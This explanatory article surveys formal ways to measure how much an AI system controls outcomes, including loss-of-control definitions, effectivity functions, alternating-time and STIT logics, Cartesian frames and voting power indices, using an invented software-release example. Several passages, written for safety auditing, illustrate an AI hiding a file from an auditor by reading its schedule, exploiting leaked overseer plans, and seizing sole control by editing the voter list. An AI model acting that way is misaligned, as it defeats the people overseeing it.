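# How to measure how much an AI system controls which outcomes occur

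## What does it mean to measure an agent's control over outcomes?

Measuring an agent's control over outcomes means assigning a number, or at least a yes or no, to how much that agent determines what happens. The agent may be a person, a committee, a company or a computer program. An outcome is one of the mutually exclusive ways a situation can turn out, such as a bill passing or failing, or a patient getting drug A, drug B or neither. Logicians, game theorists, information theorists, philosophers of causation and researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards) have all proposed formal definitions, mostly for their own purposes. The same agent in the same situation can score high on one definition and zero on another.

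AI researchers study this question because AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions. When a system reviews code or approves payments, its operators want to know how much of the result it controls and how much they still control. This worry is usually called "loss of control".

### Loss of what?

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act, lists loss of control among four systemic risks that they must assess. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces the Code's description of this risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control more strictly: AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026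 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both AI systems that undermine control measures and people who passively cede control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) use the term for cases where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system.

These definitions cover different events. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *The Loss of Control Playbook* and found no common definition. Authors differ on how capable the system has to be, whether humans lose control or only oversight, and whether they can ever recover it. Other industries use the term differently again. In road safety it can mean that a car yaws off the driver's intended path, and in cybersecurity that someone has gained access to personal data. Stix and colleagues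 instead sorted twelve scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence into "deviation", "bounded" and "strict" loss of control. This scale is useful for planning, but it grades the damage rather than the control. A trading program that its owner cannot stop for a week would rank near the bottom if it lost no money.

"Predict or steer" hides a gap too. Astronomers predict eclipses to the second and steer none of them.

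### Control as the setting and getting of goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even authors who discuss loss of control at length seldom first establish what control is. They define it as the ability to "set and get goals", which means choosing goals that are plausibly within reach, but not a foregone conclusion, and then achieving them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world or a set of such states.

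Each condition rules out a different kind of case. Nobody controls travel faster than light, because it is physically impossible. A person who wins the lottery without cheating does not control the win, because they could not have won reliably. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because it happens without any human action.

Chin and colleagues separate the entity that sets a goal from the system that achieves it. If a person wants an office kept within two degrees of 20°C, the person is the entity, and the thermostat and heater are the system. On their account, an entity is in control only if it can set goals and change them later. Its system must have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning enough capacity to counter disturbances from the environment. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks requisite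 variety, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. If parts of the system have their own goals, those goals must also be sufficiently aligned with the overall goal.

Control comes in degrees, and it depends on who holds it and at what level. A company can lose control of one department's spending and still control the overall direction of the business. Humans can also lose control without any AI system gaining it. When a court is flooded with AI-generated fake evidence, it has less control over its cases, even though no AI system decides them. Measuring how much an AI system controls is therefore not enough to determine how much control people have lost.

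Some theorists, such as Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, think control over a social system is a fantasy because outsiders can only perturb the system, never command it. The reply is that the alternative they recommend, observing how a system operates and shaping the conditions around it, comes very close to indirect control. This reply seems good enough for the purpose of measurement, since shaping conditions changes what happens and we can measure that change.

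The definition is still not a measure, because Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal. They also list situations in which several agents respond to one another as a topic for further work. The formal measures fill in much of this, but they deal almost entirely with achieving goals and barely address whether an agent can choose its own.

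### A running example

We can compare the measures using a small example. A software change waits for release over three days, and an AI system has a role in deciding whether and when it is released. Three rules could govern that role.

| Rule | How the change gets released | Ways it can turn out | If the AI never passes it or votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | On the day the AI passes it; it lapses if the AI has not passed it by day 3 | Day 1, day 2, day 3 or never | Never released |
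| Delay rule | On the day the AI passes it, or on day 3 regardless | Day 1, day 2 or day 3 | Released on day 3 |
| Majority rule | The AI and two human reviewers vote once; two votes release it | Released or not released | Released only if both reviewers vote for it |

The AI acts alone under both the veto rule and the delay rule. The rules differ only in what happens on day 3 if the AI has held the change back. Because of this difference, the AI cannot stop the release under the delay rule, but it can still influence its date. The example is invented, and its figures are all calculated from these rules rather than taken from published work.

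### Four choices behind every measure

Researchers have proposed several ways to measure an agent's influence. In a post on agency and causality, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues mention channel capacity from information theory, performative power (roughly, how far the operator of an algorithm can change the behaviour of the people who use it) and power in Markov decision processes, a type of model described below. Anyone who applies such a measure has to make four choices, and much apparent disagreement about how much control an agent has arises because people make these choices differently.

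How much control an AI has depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. The AI under the delay rule has something to decide only if outcomes include the day of release, not just "released" and "not released". MacDermott and colleagues likewise treat agency as relative to a "frame", which the variables in a model define. In their example, Mr Jones can turn his lawn sprinkler on or off. If it breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden. A description can also be too fine. If outcomes include the AI's own log entries, any system that can write to a log has some control.

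The agent's measured effect also depends on the baseline, the course of events we compare it with. Suppose the AI, under the veto rule, passes the change on day 2. It made the release happen compared with an AI that does nothing, but delayed it by a day compared with a reviewer who would have passed the change at once.

Researchers who study side effects, the unwanted changes that a trained agent makes while pursuing its goal, have worked through the options in most detail. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) split a side-effect penalty into a baseline and a measure of distance from it, and showed that a poor baseline produces odd behaviour whichever distance measure is used. In one small simulated world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten meal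 counts as a change to avoid, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. Changing the baseline to what would have happened if the agent had never acted fixes this problem but creates another. An agent rewarded for lifting a vase off a belt then puts it back to break, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a stepwise baseline, which compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that one step.

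*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that every baseline involves an assumption about how the environment reached its current state. When the environment is partly random, there may be no single course of events to compare with. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test environment for side effects, therefore compares the distribution of states that could follow from the agent's actions with the distribution that could follow from inaction.

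The baseline also shows a weakness in the definition by Chin and colleagues, which treats a goal that inaction reliably achieves as a foregone conclusion. Read literally, the definition gives an AI under the veto rule no control over blocking a change, since the AI blocks it by doing nothing. Their sunrise example suggests a better test, which is whether the outcome would happen whatever the agent did. By that test the veto is real control, because the AI could have let the change through.

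Most situations contain other agents, so measuring an AI's control requires an assumption about what they do. Under the majority rule, the AI's vote decides every release if the reviewers always split and none if they always vote alike. One can assume the worst and count only the outcomes the AI could secure however the reviewers vote. One can also assign a probability to each pattern of votes, or suppose that the reviewers have their own aims and respond to what the AI is likely to do. No single assumption is right for every question. The worst case suits questions about what the AI can guarantee, and observed voting habits suit questions about what its vote has done in practice.

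The last choice is between potential and exercised control. Potential control is what an agent could bring about, whether or not it does. Exercised control is how much the agent's actual behaviour changed what happened. For example, an AI that passes every change on day 1 under the veto rule has blocked none of them, although it could have blocked them all. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) discusses a philosophical notion related to potential control, "power to", as opposed to power over other people, and whether computing systems can exercise power.

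Chin and colleagues make a similar distinction between intrinsic variety, what a system can do, and effective variety, what it will do. Their example is a heater that is powerful enough for the room but set never to run at full power. They hold that being in control requires effective variety, which is in slight tension with a definition that begins from an ability. AI safety researchers have their own version of the distinction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control would require capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them and a deployment that gives the opportunity. Capability and opportunity affect potential control, and propensity determines how much of it the system exercises. A year of logs in which an AI reviewer never blocked a release is therefore good evidence about the control it exercised, but almost no evidence about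 what it could have blocked.

### The basic tools

The formal measures share some mathematics, starting with the probability distribution over outcomes. It gives each outcome a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the AI flips a fair coin each day while the change is waiting, and lets it through if the coin lands heads. Under the veto rule, the change goes out on day 1 with probability 1/2, on day 2 with probability 1/4 and on day 3 with probability 1/8, and it lapses with probability 1/8. Under the delay rule, the probabilities for the three days are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, because a change still waiting on day 3 goes out that day.

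A bit is the unit of information. Learning which of two equally likely outcomes occurred yields one bit, four equally likely outcomes yield two, and eight yield three. For unequal probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ the average yield is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

A coin that lands heads nine times in ten yields about 0.47 bits per toss, because the result is usually predictable. Bits alone measure uncertainty rather than control, so a lottery draw yields many bits even though nobody controls the result.

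In mathematics, a game consists of players, the choices open to each player, and a rule that assigns an outcome to every combination of choices. A majority vote among three players with two choices each is a game with eight combinations. Game theorists usually add the players' preferences to predict how people will play, but we can often work out what a player could bring about without knowing those preferences.

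A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation. "Hold on day 1, pass on day 2" is a policy for the veto rule, and so is the daily coin flip, since a policy can choose actions at random.

Policies belong with the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. In the form that Krakovna and colleagues use, it has five parts:

- a set of states $S$;
- a set of actions $A$;
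- a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a transition function $p(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability that the next state is $s'$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its face value.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Krakovna and colleagues also include an action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step, which gives them their inaction baseline. The veto rule fits this form. The states are "waiting on day 1", "waiting on day 2", "waiting on day 3", "released" and "lapsed", and "released" splits into three if the date matters. The actions are "pass" and "hold", and holding has the same effect as being switched off.

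A Markov decision process has only one agent. Anyone else, such as the person at the end of the sushi belt, is part of the transition function, and their actions have fixed probabilities. Writing the majority rule in this form therefore requires specifying how likely each reviewer is to vote for release, whereas a game leaves their votes unspecified.

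## Can the agent force or block an outcome on its own?

For each set of outcomes, we can check whether the AI could guarantee an outcome in that set even if the other agents acted in the worst possible way. The answer is yes or no, and we can find it from the rules alone, without probabilities.

### Effectivity functions

Moulin and Peleg introduced the standard tool in 1982 to study voting in committees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017), an effectivity function $E$ assigns to each coalition $C$ a collection of sets of outcomes. A set $X$ is in $E(C)$ when $C$ can make sure that the outcome lies in $X$, and so can rule out everything outside $X$. The coalition may still be unable to choose which member of $X$ occurs. For a game, the definition is

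$$X \in E(C) \iff \exists \sigma_C \; \forall \sigma_{\overline{C}} : \; o(\sigma_C, \sigma_{\overline{C}}) \in X ,$$

where $\sigma_C$ is a joint strategy for the members of $C$, $\sigma_{\overline{C}}$ is a joint strategy for everyone else, and $o$ gives the outcome. In words, $C$ has one strategy that works against anything the others might do.

Effectivity functions are closed under supersets, meaning that a coalition that can guarantee $X$ can also guarantee any set that contains $X$. For example, a coalition that can guarantee release on day 1 can also guarantee release on day 1 or day 2. The set $W$ of all outcomes is therefore in every coalition's collection, so its presence doesn't distinguish one coalition from another, and a coalition whose collection is just $\{W\}$ has no power.

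Under the veto rule the AI is the only player. It can pass the change on day 1, day 2 or day 3, or never pass it, and each policy leads to a different outcome. The AI can therefore force any of the four outcomes. Forcing an outcome also guarantees every set that contains it, so the AI can guarantee any of the 15 non-empty sets of outcomes.

The majority rule takes a table. Each row is one of the AI's votes and each column is one way the reviewers might vote.

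| | Both reviewers for | Only the first for | Only the second for | Both against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI for** | Released | Released | Released | Not released |
| **AI against** | Released | Not released | Not released | Not released |

The AI can guarantee that the outcome falls in a set only if that set contains every outcome in at least one row. Both rows contain both outcomes, so the AI's collection is $\{W\}$, which means it can't force or block either outcome alone. The same is true of each reviewer. But any two of the three voters can force either result, so two parties can fully control the outcome together even when neither can force or block anything alone.

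Blocking needs separate attention because it is easy to overlook. The encyclopedia's main example is the Council of the European Economic Community between 1958 and 1973. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. An act proposed by the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. No country could pass or block such an act alone. Luxembourg's vote never affected the result, because it could do so only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favor, and their votes always added up to an even number.

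The entry assigns $\{W\}$ to every coalition with fewer than 12 votes. This is correct for passing an act but wrong for blocking one, at least if "not adopted" counts as an outcome. France and Germany together had eight votes, which left the other members with nine, too few to pass an act, so the two could block any act by voting against it. An auditor who only asks which results an AI can bring about would also miss its power to block results.

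The definition also assumes that $C$ commits to its strategy without seeing what the others choose. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2026) gives a small game in which this matters. Agents $a$ and $b$ each pick option 1 or option 2, and $b$ wins if the picks match. Agent $b$ cannot force a match, since $a$ may pick the other option, but if $b$ sees $a$'s pick first, it can always match it. Game theorists say an agent has α-effectivity if it has one strategy that beats every choice by the others. It has β-effectivity, which is easier to have, if for every choice by the others it has some strategy that beats that choice.

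Whether an AI can force an outcome can depend on what it knows when it acts. Suppose an AI is trying to hide a file from an auditor who will inspect one of two servers. It can guarantee success if it can read the auditor's schedule before placing the file, but not if it has to choose a server without knowing which one will be inspected.

Under the majority rule, seeing the other votes first does not help the AI, because it still cannot overturn two reviewers who agree. Newman and colleagues show more generally that the order of choice makes no difference if, for every set $X$, either a coalition can force $X$ or the remaining agents can force an outcome outside $X$. The majority rule meets this condition because one side always has at least two of the three votes.

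### Turning abilities into formulas

A table is enough for three voters. For larger systems, researchers write claims about ability as formulas and use software to check them against a model, which is called model checking. In coalition logic, which Marc Pauly introduced in 2001, the formula $[C]\varphi$ means that coalition $C$ can make the statement $\varphi$ true in the next step. This formula holds exactly when the set of outcomes in which $\varphi$ is true belongs to $E(C)$.

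Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman developed, covers many steps. As Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, explain, the formula $\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle$ followed by a statement about the future means that coalition $A$ has a strategy that makes this statement true whatever the others do. Four operators describe the future:

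- $X\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true in the next state;
- $F\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true at some point;
- $G\varphi$: $\varphi$ is true from now on;
- $\varphi\, U \psi$: $\varphi$ stays true until $\psi$ becomes true.

Coalition logic is the part of ATL that uses only $X$, since $[A]\varphi$ means the same as $\langle\langle A \rangle\rangle X\varphi$. Other versions of ATL add explicit deadlines.

The model lists the states, the actions open to each agent in each state, and the next state for every combination of actions. In Jamroga and Penczek's running example, two robots push a carriage from opposite sides around a track with three positions. Each robot pushes or waits, and if both do the same, the carriage stays where it is. Neither robot can force the carriage into position 1, because the other can always cancel the move. But if the carriage starts at position 0, the first robot can block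 it from ever reaching position 1 by waiting at position 0 and pushing at position 2.

For example, the software can check the formula $\langle\langle \text{AI} \rangle\rangle G\,\neg\text{released}$, which means that the AI can keep the change from ever being released.

1. Start with all the states in which the change is not released.
2. Remove every state from which the AI has no action that keeps the next state inside the set, whatever anyone else does.
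3. Repeat the removal until the set stops shrinking. The formula is true in the states that remain.

| | Veto rule | Delay rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | Day 1, day 2, day 3, lapsed | Day 1, day 2, day 3 |
| **After round 1** | Day 1, day 2, day 3, lapsed | Day 1, day 2 |
| **After round 2** | (finished) | Day 1 |
| **After round 3** | (finished) | None |

Under the veto rule, the algorithm removes no states, because the AI can hold in every waiting state and a lapsed change stays lapsed. Under the delay rule, it removes day 3 first, because the change goes out that day regardless. It then removes day 2, because holding leads to day 3 and passing releases the change, and then day 1 for the same reason. The formula is therefore true on day 1 under the veto rule and false under the delay rule. When the formula is true, the algorithm also finds a strategy, which here is to hold every day.

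The running time is proportional to the length of the formula multiplied by the number of transitions in the model. The number of transitions can grow exponentially with the number of agents. For example, three voters with two options each produce 8 combinations of votes per state, and thirty voters produce more than a billion.

A formula about an agent's ability can also be true when the agent has no influence on the outcome. Under the delay rule, $\langle\langle \text{AI} \rangle\rangle F\,\text{released}$ is true, meaning the AI has a strategy that ensures the change is eventually released. But $\langle\langle \emptyset \rangle\rangle F\,\text{released}$, the same claim about a coalition with no members, is also true, because the change is released whatever anyone does. Anyone using ATL to measure control should therefore check each formula for both the agent and the empty coalition, and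 credit the agent only if the results differ.

### Who chooses first

In standard ATL, all agents act simultaneously in each state. Newman and colleagues instead attach an order of agents to each formula. In the order $(a, b, c)$, agent $a$ chooses first, $b$ chooses knowing $a$'s action, and $c$ chooses knowing both. In their matching game, $\langle\langle \{b\} \rangle\rangle X\,\text{win}$ is false in standard ATL but true under this order.

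A coalition provably never loses power if its members get to respond to more of their opponents. When the agents choose in a fixed order, either the coalition can force $\varphi$ in the next state or the remaining agents can force its opposite. When they choose simultaneously, neither side may be able to force anything, as in the matching game.

The order of the agents can represent what each one knows as well as when it acts. Newman and colleagues show that it makes no difference to these formulas whether a later agent sees only the earlier agents' current actions or knows their whole strategies. One can therefore state that two agents cannot achieve something without knowing an opponent's move, but could if one of them learned it. In AI oversight, one can use this to state precisely what an AI system would gain from a leak of the overseer's plans.

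With this extra detail, checking still takes time polynomial in the model's size if the model is written as a full list of transitions. Large models must be written more compactly, and checking them is then PSPACE-complete, so the memory needed grows only polynomially but the time may grow exponentially.

### Seeing to it that

STIT logic, short for "seeing to it that", describes what an agent's present choice guarantees, so it is closer to exercised control than ATL, which describes potential control. Nuel Belnap and John Horty developed its best-known form. In their models, many possible histories branch from each moment. An agent's choice narrows them to one group, and the choices of others determine which history in that group occurs.

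*A Computationally Grounded Logic of 'Seeing-to-it-that'* (2022) distinguishes two versions of "seeing to it that". In the Chellas version, a group sees to it that $\varphi$ if its current choices guarantee $\varphi$ regardless of what everyone else chooses. The deliberative version also requires that $\varphi$ not already be settled, so that agents don't count as seeing to it that the sun rises.

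On day 3 under the delay rule, an AI that passes the change satisfies the Chellas version for "the change is released". It fails the deliberative version, since holding would have led to the same result. Under the veto rule, an AI that holds on day 3 satisfies the deliberative version for "the change lapses". Blocking by inaction therefore counts, though it would not under a literal reading of the definition by Chin and colleagues.

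Suppose two reviewers split over releasing a change, and the AI's vote decides in favor. The AI is pivotal, but under STIT it did not see to it that the change was released, because both reviewers could have voted against it. The AI and the reviewer who voted in favor saw to the release together. Voting indices instead measure how often an agent is pivotal. Emiliano Lorini and Giovanni Sartor have also used STIT to define influence over other people's choices.

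Classic STIT is hard to use in practice. Its models are usually infinite, so software cannot check formulas against them directly. Once groups of agents are involved, no algorithm can decide in general whether a formula is satisfiable, meaning true in some model.

### Owning variables

A more practical approach is to describe the world with yes-or-no variables and record who can set each one. Wiebe van der Hoek and Michael Wooldridge introduced this idea as the coalition logic of propositional control. Each variable has exactly one owner, and only that owner can make it true or false. A coalition can force a statement to be true exactly when it can set its own variables so that the statement holds whatever values the other variables take.

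No single voter controls the result of a majority vote, so *Relaxing Exclusive Control in Boolean Games* (Belardinelli, Grandi and colleagues, 2017) lets several agents control the same variable and combines their choices with a rule. The result of the vote is then one variable that all the voters control. The paper also shows how to translate such a model into one where a single agent controls each variable. Each agent sets a private copy of the shared variable, and a dummy agent reads the copies and sets the real variable according to the rule. Each step of the original model becomes two, but the translation is efficient, so software built for models with exclusive control still works.

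This is a much weaker sense of "control", though, because all three voters control the release variable and none of them can force its value. In another of the paper's examples, two agents share a variable that becomes true only if both set it to true, so either agent alone can keep it false. A list of who controls which variable therefore means little without the rule that combines their choices.

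*A Computationally Grounded Logic of 'Seeing-to-it-that'* extends propositional control by letting agents change who controls what. A state in this model records the value of each variable, who controls it, and who is attempting to change it. If an agent controls a variable and attempts to change it, its value flips in the next state. Control and attempts are themselves variables, so one agent can control whether another agent controls something or tries to change it.

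In one example, agent 1 controls the heating in a room and agent 2 controls the window. Agent 1 can also give agent 2 orders, which the model represents as control over what agent 2 attempts. At first the heating is off and the window is open. Agent 1 switches on the heating and orders agent 2 to close the window. After one step the heating is on and agent 2 has a new goal. After two steps the window is closed, although agent 1 never controlled it directly.

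The same model covers Ulysses and the sirens. The sirens can change what Ulysses attempts, so if he keeps control over where he goes, they can make him swim to their island. By having himself tied to the mast, he gives up that control and deliberately sees to it that he stays on the ship. An agent can therefore exercise control by giving up an ability. Software can check such formulas because the models are finite, although the problem is again PSPACE-complete.

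Second-order control matters for AI systems with administrative access. Suppose an AI has no vote on releases but can edit the list of voters. It can't force a release in one step, but it can in two, by making itself the only voter and then voting. An audit that leaves permissions out of the model would find that this AI has no control.

### Ensuring and preventing

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was looking for a better general model of agency when he proposed a definition of control that requires an agent to be able to both force and block an outcome. According to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, traditional models take as given the boundary between agent and environment and one way of dividing the world into variables.

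A Cartesian frame is a table. Its rows are the options open to the agent, its columns are the ways the environment could be, and each cell contains the world that results. The table for the majority rule above is a Cartesian frame with two rows and four columns. Writing $a \cdot e$ for the world in row $a$ and column $e$, Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines three collections of sets of worlds:

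$$\text{Ensure} = \{S \subseteq W \mid \exists a \, \forall e : a \cdot e \in S\}$$

$$\text{Prevent} = \{S \subseteq W \mid \exists a \, \forall e : a \cdot e \notin S\}$$

$$\text{Ctrl} = \text{Ensure} \cap \text{Prevent}$$

The agent controls $S$ if one of its options guarantees that the world ends up in $S$ and another guarantees that it does not. Garrabrant later restated these definitions using category theory.

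Ensure is the same as α-effectivity for one agent, with everyone else treated as part of the environment. Control in Garrabrant's sense also requires that the agent be able to prevent $S$, a condition similar to but stronger than the extra one in deliberative STIT. Suppose either the AI or a reviewer can release a change alone. If the AI releases it, the AI deliberately sees to it that the change goes out, since the change might otherwise not have gone out. But the AI does not control the release in Garrabrant's sense, because it cannot stop the reviewer from releasing the change. If both had to approve, the AI could prevent the release but not ensure it. Either ability can matter to someone worried about what an AI might do, so Ensure and Prevent are worth reporting separately.

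Under the veto rule, the AI controls 14 of the 16 subsets of the four outcomes, all except the empty set and the full set. For example, it can ensure "released on some day" by passing the change on day 1 and prevent it by never passing the change. Under the delay rule, the AI can still ensure or prevent "released on day 1", but it can only ensure "released on some day", so it controls when the change is released but not whether it is. Under the majority rule, it controls none of the subsets.

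*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) gives a fuller treatment, including a calculus for how an agent's available actions change with the level of description, for example when we merge the three release days into a single outcome.

### Near misses and unknown strategies

None of these definitions measures degrees of control. One voter among three counts as powerless, and so does one voter among three million. Counting controllable sets would give degrees, but the count depends heavily on how finely we describe the outcomes. The AI has 14 controllable sets under the veto rule and 6 under the delay rule, where only three outcomes are possible. If we split day 1 into morning and afternoon, and the AI can choose between them, its 14 sets under the veto rule become 30.

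The definitions are also very sensitive to rare events. If the release server fails once in a million attempts and the model includes that failure, the AI cannot force a release. An AI that could talk both reviewers into anything 99% of the time could not force a release either. A "no" therefore means only that the AI cannot guarantee the outcome, though it may still get its way almost every time.

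Errors in the other direction come from ignoring what the agent knows. Suppose that passing a change requires a six-digit code that the AI does not have. One of the million possible codes works, so typing that code is a winning strategy. Standard ATL assumes that agents always know the exact state, so it counts the AI as able to pass the change. But the AI may know that some code works without knowing which one. Jamroga and Penczek say that an agent has a winning strategy "de dicto" if it knows that one exists, and "de re" if it knows which strategy it is. An agent can win reliably only if it has the strategy de re.

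The first robot could keep the carriage out of position 1 by waiting when the carriage is at position 0 and pushing when it is at position 2. But the robot can't carry out this plan if it can only sense the colour of the floor and those two positions have the same colour. An agent can only carry out a strategy that prescribes the same action in states that look the same to it.

Agents can regain the ability to force an outcome by sharing information. In another of Jamroga and Penczek's examples, a company must decide how to start production but cannot tell which of three phases the market is in. One expert can recognise only the first phase, and another only the third. During the second phase, neither can identify a winning strategy alone, but together they can rule out the other two phases and find one. Several AI systems that exchange messages could gain control in the same way, without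 gaining any new actions.

Partial knowledge also makes it much harder to check whether an agent can force an outcome. Software can no longer build a strategy one state at a time, because the agent must choose the same action in every state it can't tell apart. The problem is undecidable for coalitions whose members have partial information and perfect memory, so no program can solve it in every case. It remains solvable for a single agent with the same information and memory, though the time needed can grow exponentially.

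A safety auditor can avoid some of this difficulty by deliberately overestimating the AI. The auditor assumes that the AI knows the exact state and, using the ordered version of ATL, lets it choose last. If the AI still cannot force the outcome, better information would not help it, provided that the model includes every action the AI can take.

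## How often is the agent's part decisive when several parties decide?

Under the majority rule, the AI cannot force or block a release alone, but its vote decides the result whenever the two reviewers disagree. Game theorists measure this kind of power by how often a voter is pivotal, meaning that the result would change if that voter alone switched sides. The measure is a number between 0 and 1 rather than a yes or no.

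### Two ways to count

The two best-known measures are the Banzhaf index and the Shapley–Shubik index. Both start from a function $v$ that describes the voting rule. For a set of voters $C$, $v(C) = 1$ if a proposal passes when exactly the members of $C$ vote for it, and $v(C) = 0$ otherwise. Voter $i$ is pivotal when the proposal fails with only $C$ in favor and passes once $i$ joins, so that $v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C) = 1$.

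The Banzhaf index is the share of the other voters' vote patterns in which $i$ is pivotal. With $n$ voters, the others can vote in $2^{n-1}$ ways, so the index is

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[ v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C) \big] .$$

Under the majority rule, the reviewers can vote in four ways. The AI is pivotal in the two where they split, so its Banzhaf index is 1/2.

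For the Shapley–Shubik index, imagine that the voters declare their support one after another in a random order. The index is the share of orderings in which $i$ supplies the vote that makes the proposal pass:

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!} \big[ v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C) \big] .$$

The fraction is the share of orderings in which the members of $C$, and no one else, come before $i$. Three voters can be ordered in six ways, and the AI casts the deciding second vote in two of them, so its Shapley–Shubik index is 1/3.

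Published figures are comparable only if they use the same scaling convention. *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series* (2025) divides the Banzhaf count by $2^n$, which would give the AI 1/4. Other researchers rescale the values to sum to 1 across all voters, which would give it 1/3.

The two indices rest on different assumptions about the other voters. The Banzhaf index treats every vote pattern as equally likely, as if each of the others tossed a fair coin. The assumption behind the Shapley–Shubik index is easier to see in a probabilistic model by Philip Straffin, which *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) credits with uniting the two. Suppose each voter favors the change with some probability $p$, and every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If each voter has a separate $p$, the chance of being pivotal is the Banzhaf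 index. If they all share one $p$, perhaps because they have all seen the same test results, it is the Shapley–Shubik index. With a shared $p$, the reviewers split with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the average is

$$\int_0^1 2p(1-p)\, dp = \frac{1}{3} .$$

The choice of assumption matters more as the number of voters grows. In a simple majority vote among 3,000,001 people, each voter's Banzhaf index is about 1 in 2,170, while the Shapley–Shubik index is 1 in 3,000,001.

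*Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) reports that the Shapley–Shubik index is the only index that satisfies four conditions: interchangeable voters get equal values, voters who never make a difference get zero, all values add up to 1, and a technical condition called transfer relates the values in different games. Making the values add up to 1 is useful for dividing credit or blame, but less suitable for measuring how often an AI's vote matters. If a release required all three votes instead of two, the AI's Shapley–Shubik index would still be 1/3, but its Banzhaf index would fall from 1/2 to 1/4 because its vote would decide the result only when both reviewers were in favor.

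Neither index distinguishes the power to force an outcome from the power to block it. If the AI and one reviewer share the decision, both indices give the AI 1/2, whether a release needs both approvals or only one.

Computer scientists know the Banzhaf index under another name. In the study of Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output, the influence of an input is the probability that flipping it changes the output when all inputs are random:

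$$\text{Inf}_i(f) = \Pr_x\big[ f(x) \neq f(x \text{ with input } i \text{ flipped}) \big] .$$

This measure equals the Banzhaf index whenever an extra yes can never turn the output from yes to no, as in ordinary votes. Reliability engineers use the same measure for the components of a machine. If a machine needs any two of its three pumps, each pump scores 1/2, as does each of three voters under majority rule.

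An agent can have high influence without being able to steer the result. Suppose a change is released if an odd number of the three voters support it. Flipping any one vote always changes the result, so each voter has influence 1, but no voter can force a release without knowing how the others voted.

### A vote without power

A voter's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015), an overview of voting among machine-learning classifiers, traces this observation back at least to Shapley and Shubik in 1954. For example, acts proposed by the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes in the Council of the European Economic Community, and we can calculate each country's power over these acts from the votes alone.

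| | Votes | Share of votes | Banzhaf index | Shapley–Shubik index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **France, Germany, Italy (each)** | 4 | 23.5% | 10/32 = 31.3% | 14/60 = 23.3% |
| **Belgium, Netherlands (each)** | 2 | 11.8% | 6/32 = 18.8% | 9/60 = 15.0% |
| **Luxembourg** | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0 |

Belgium, for example, was pivotal when the other countries cast 10 or 11 votes in favor. That required yes votes from the Netherlands and exactly two of the three large countries, and there are three ways to choose those two. Luxembourg could vote either way in each case, so Belgium was pivotal in 6 of the 32 patterns of the other countries' votes. Belgium had half of France's votes but 60% of France's Banzhaf index. Luxembourg's index was zero because its vote could never affect the result.

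Acts that the Commission had not proposed needed 12 votes from at least four countries, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Luxembourg's single vote had no power over acts the Commission proposed, but under this rule it could be pivotal in one case, when the three large countries voted in favor and Belgium and the Netherlands voted against. This gave Luxembourg a Banzhaf index of 1/32 and a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/60.

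### Handing parts of a system to an adversary

Most software has no votes to count, but its components still make choices that together determine whether it works. Mascle, Baier and colleagues (2021), in *Responsibility and verification*, extended the Shapley value, of which the Shapley–Shubik index is a special case, to such systems. Their "importance value" measures how much a part of a system matters for meeting a specification, which is a formula about how the system should behave over time. The calculation has three steps:

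1. Choose a set of parts $C$. A cooperative player makes all the choices in those parts and tries to meet the specification, while an adversary makes all the other choices and tries to violate it.
2. Set $v(C) = 1$ if the cooperative player has a strategy that always wins, and $v(C) = 0$ otherwise.
3. Do this for every set of parts and calculate the Shapley value of $v$ for each part.

We can also picture the cooperative player handing the parts to the adversary one at a time, in random order. A part's importance is the probability that the adversary first becomes able to win when it receives that part.

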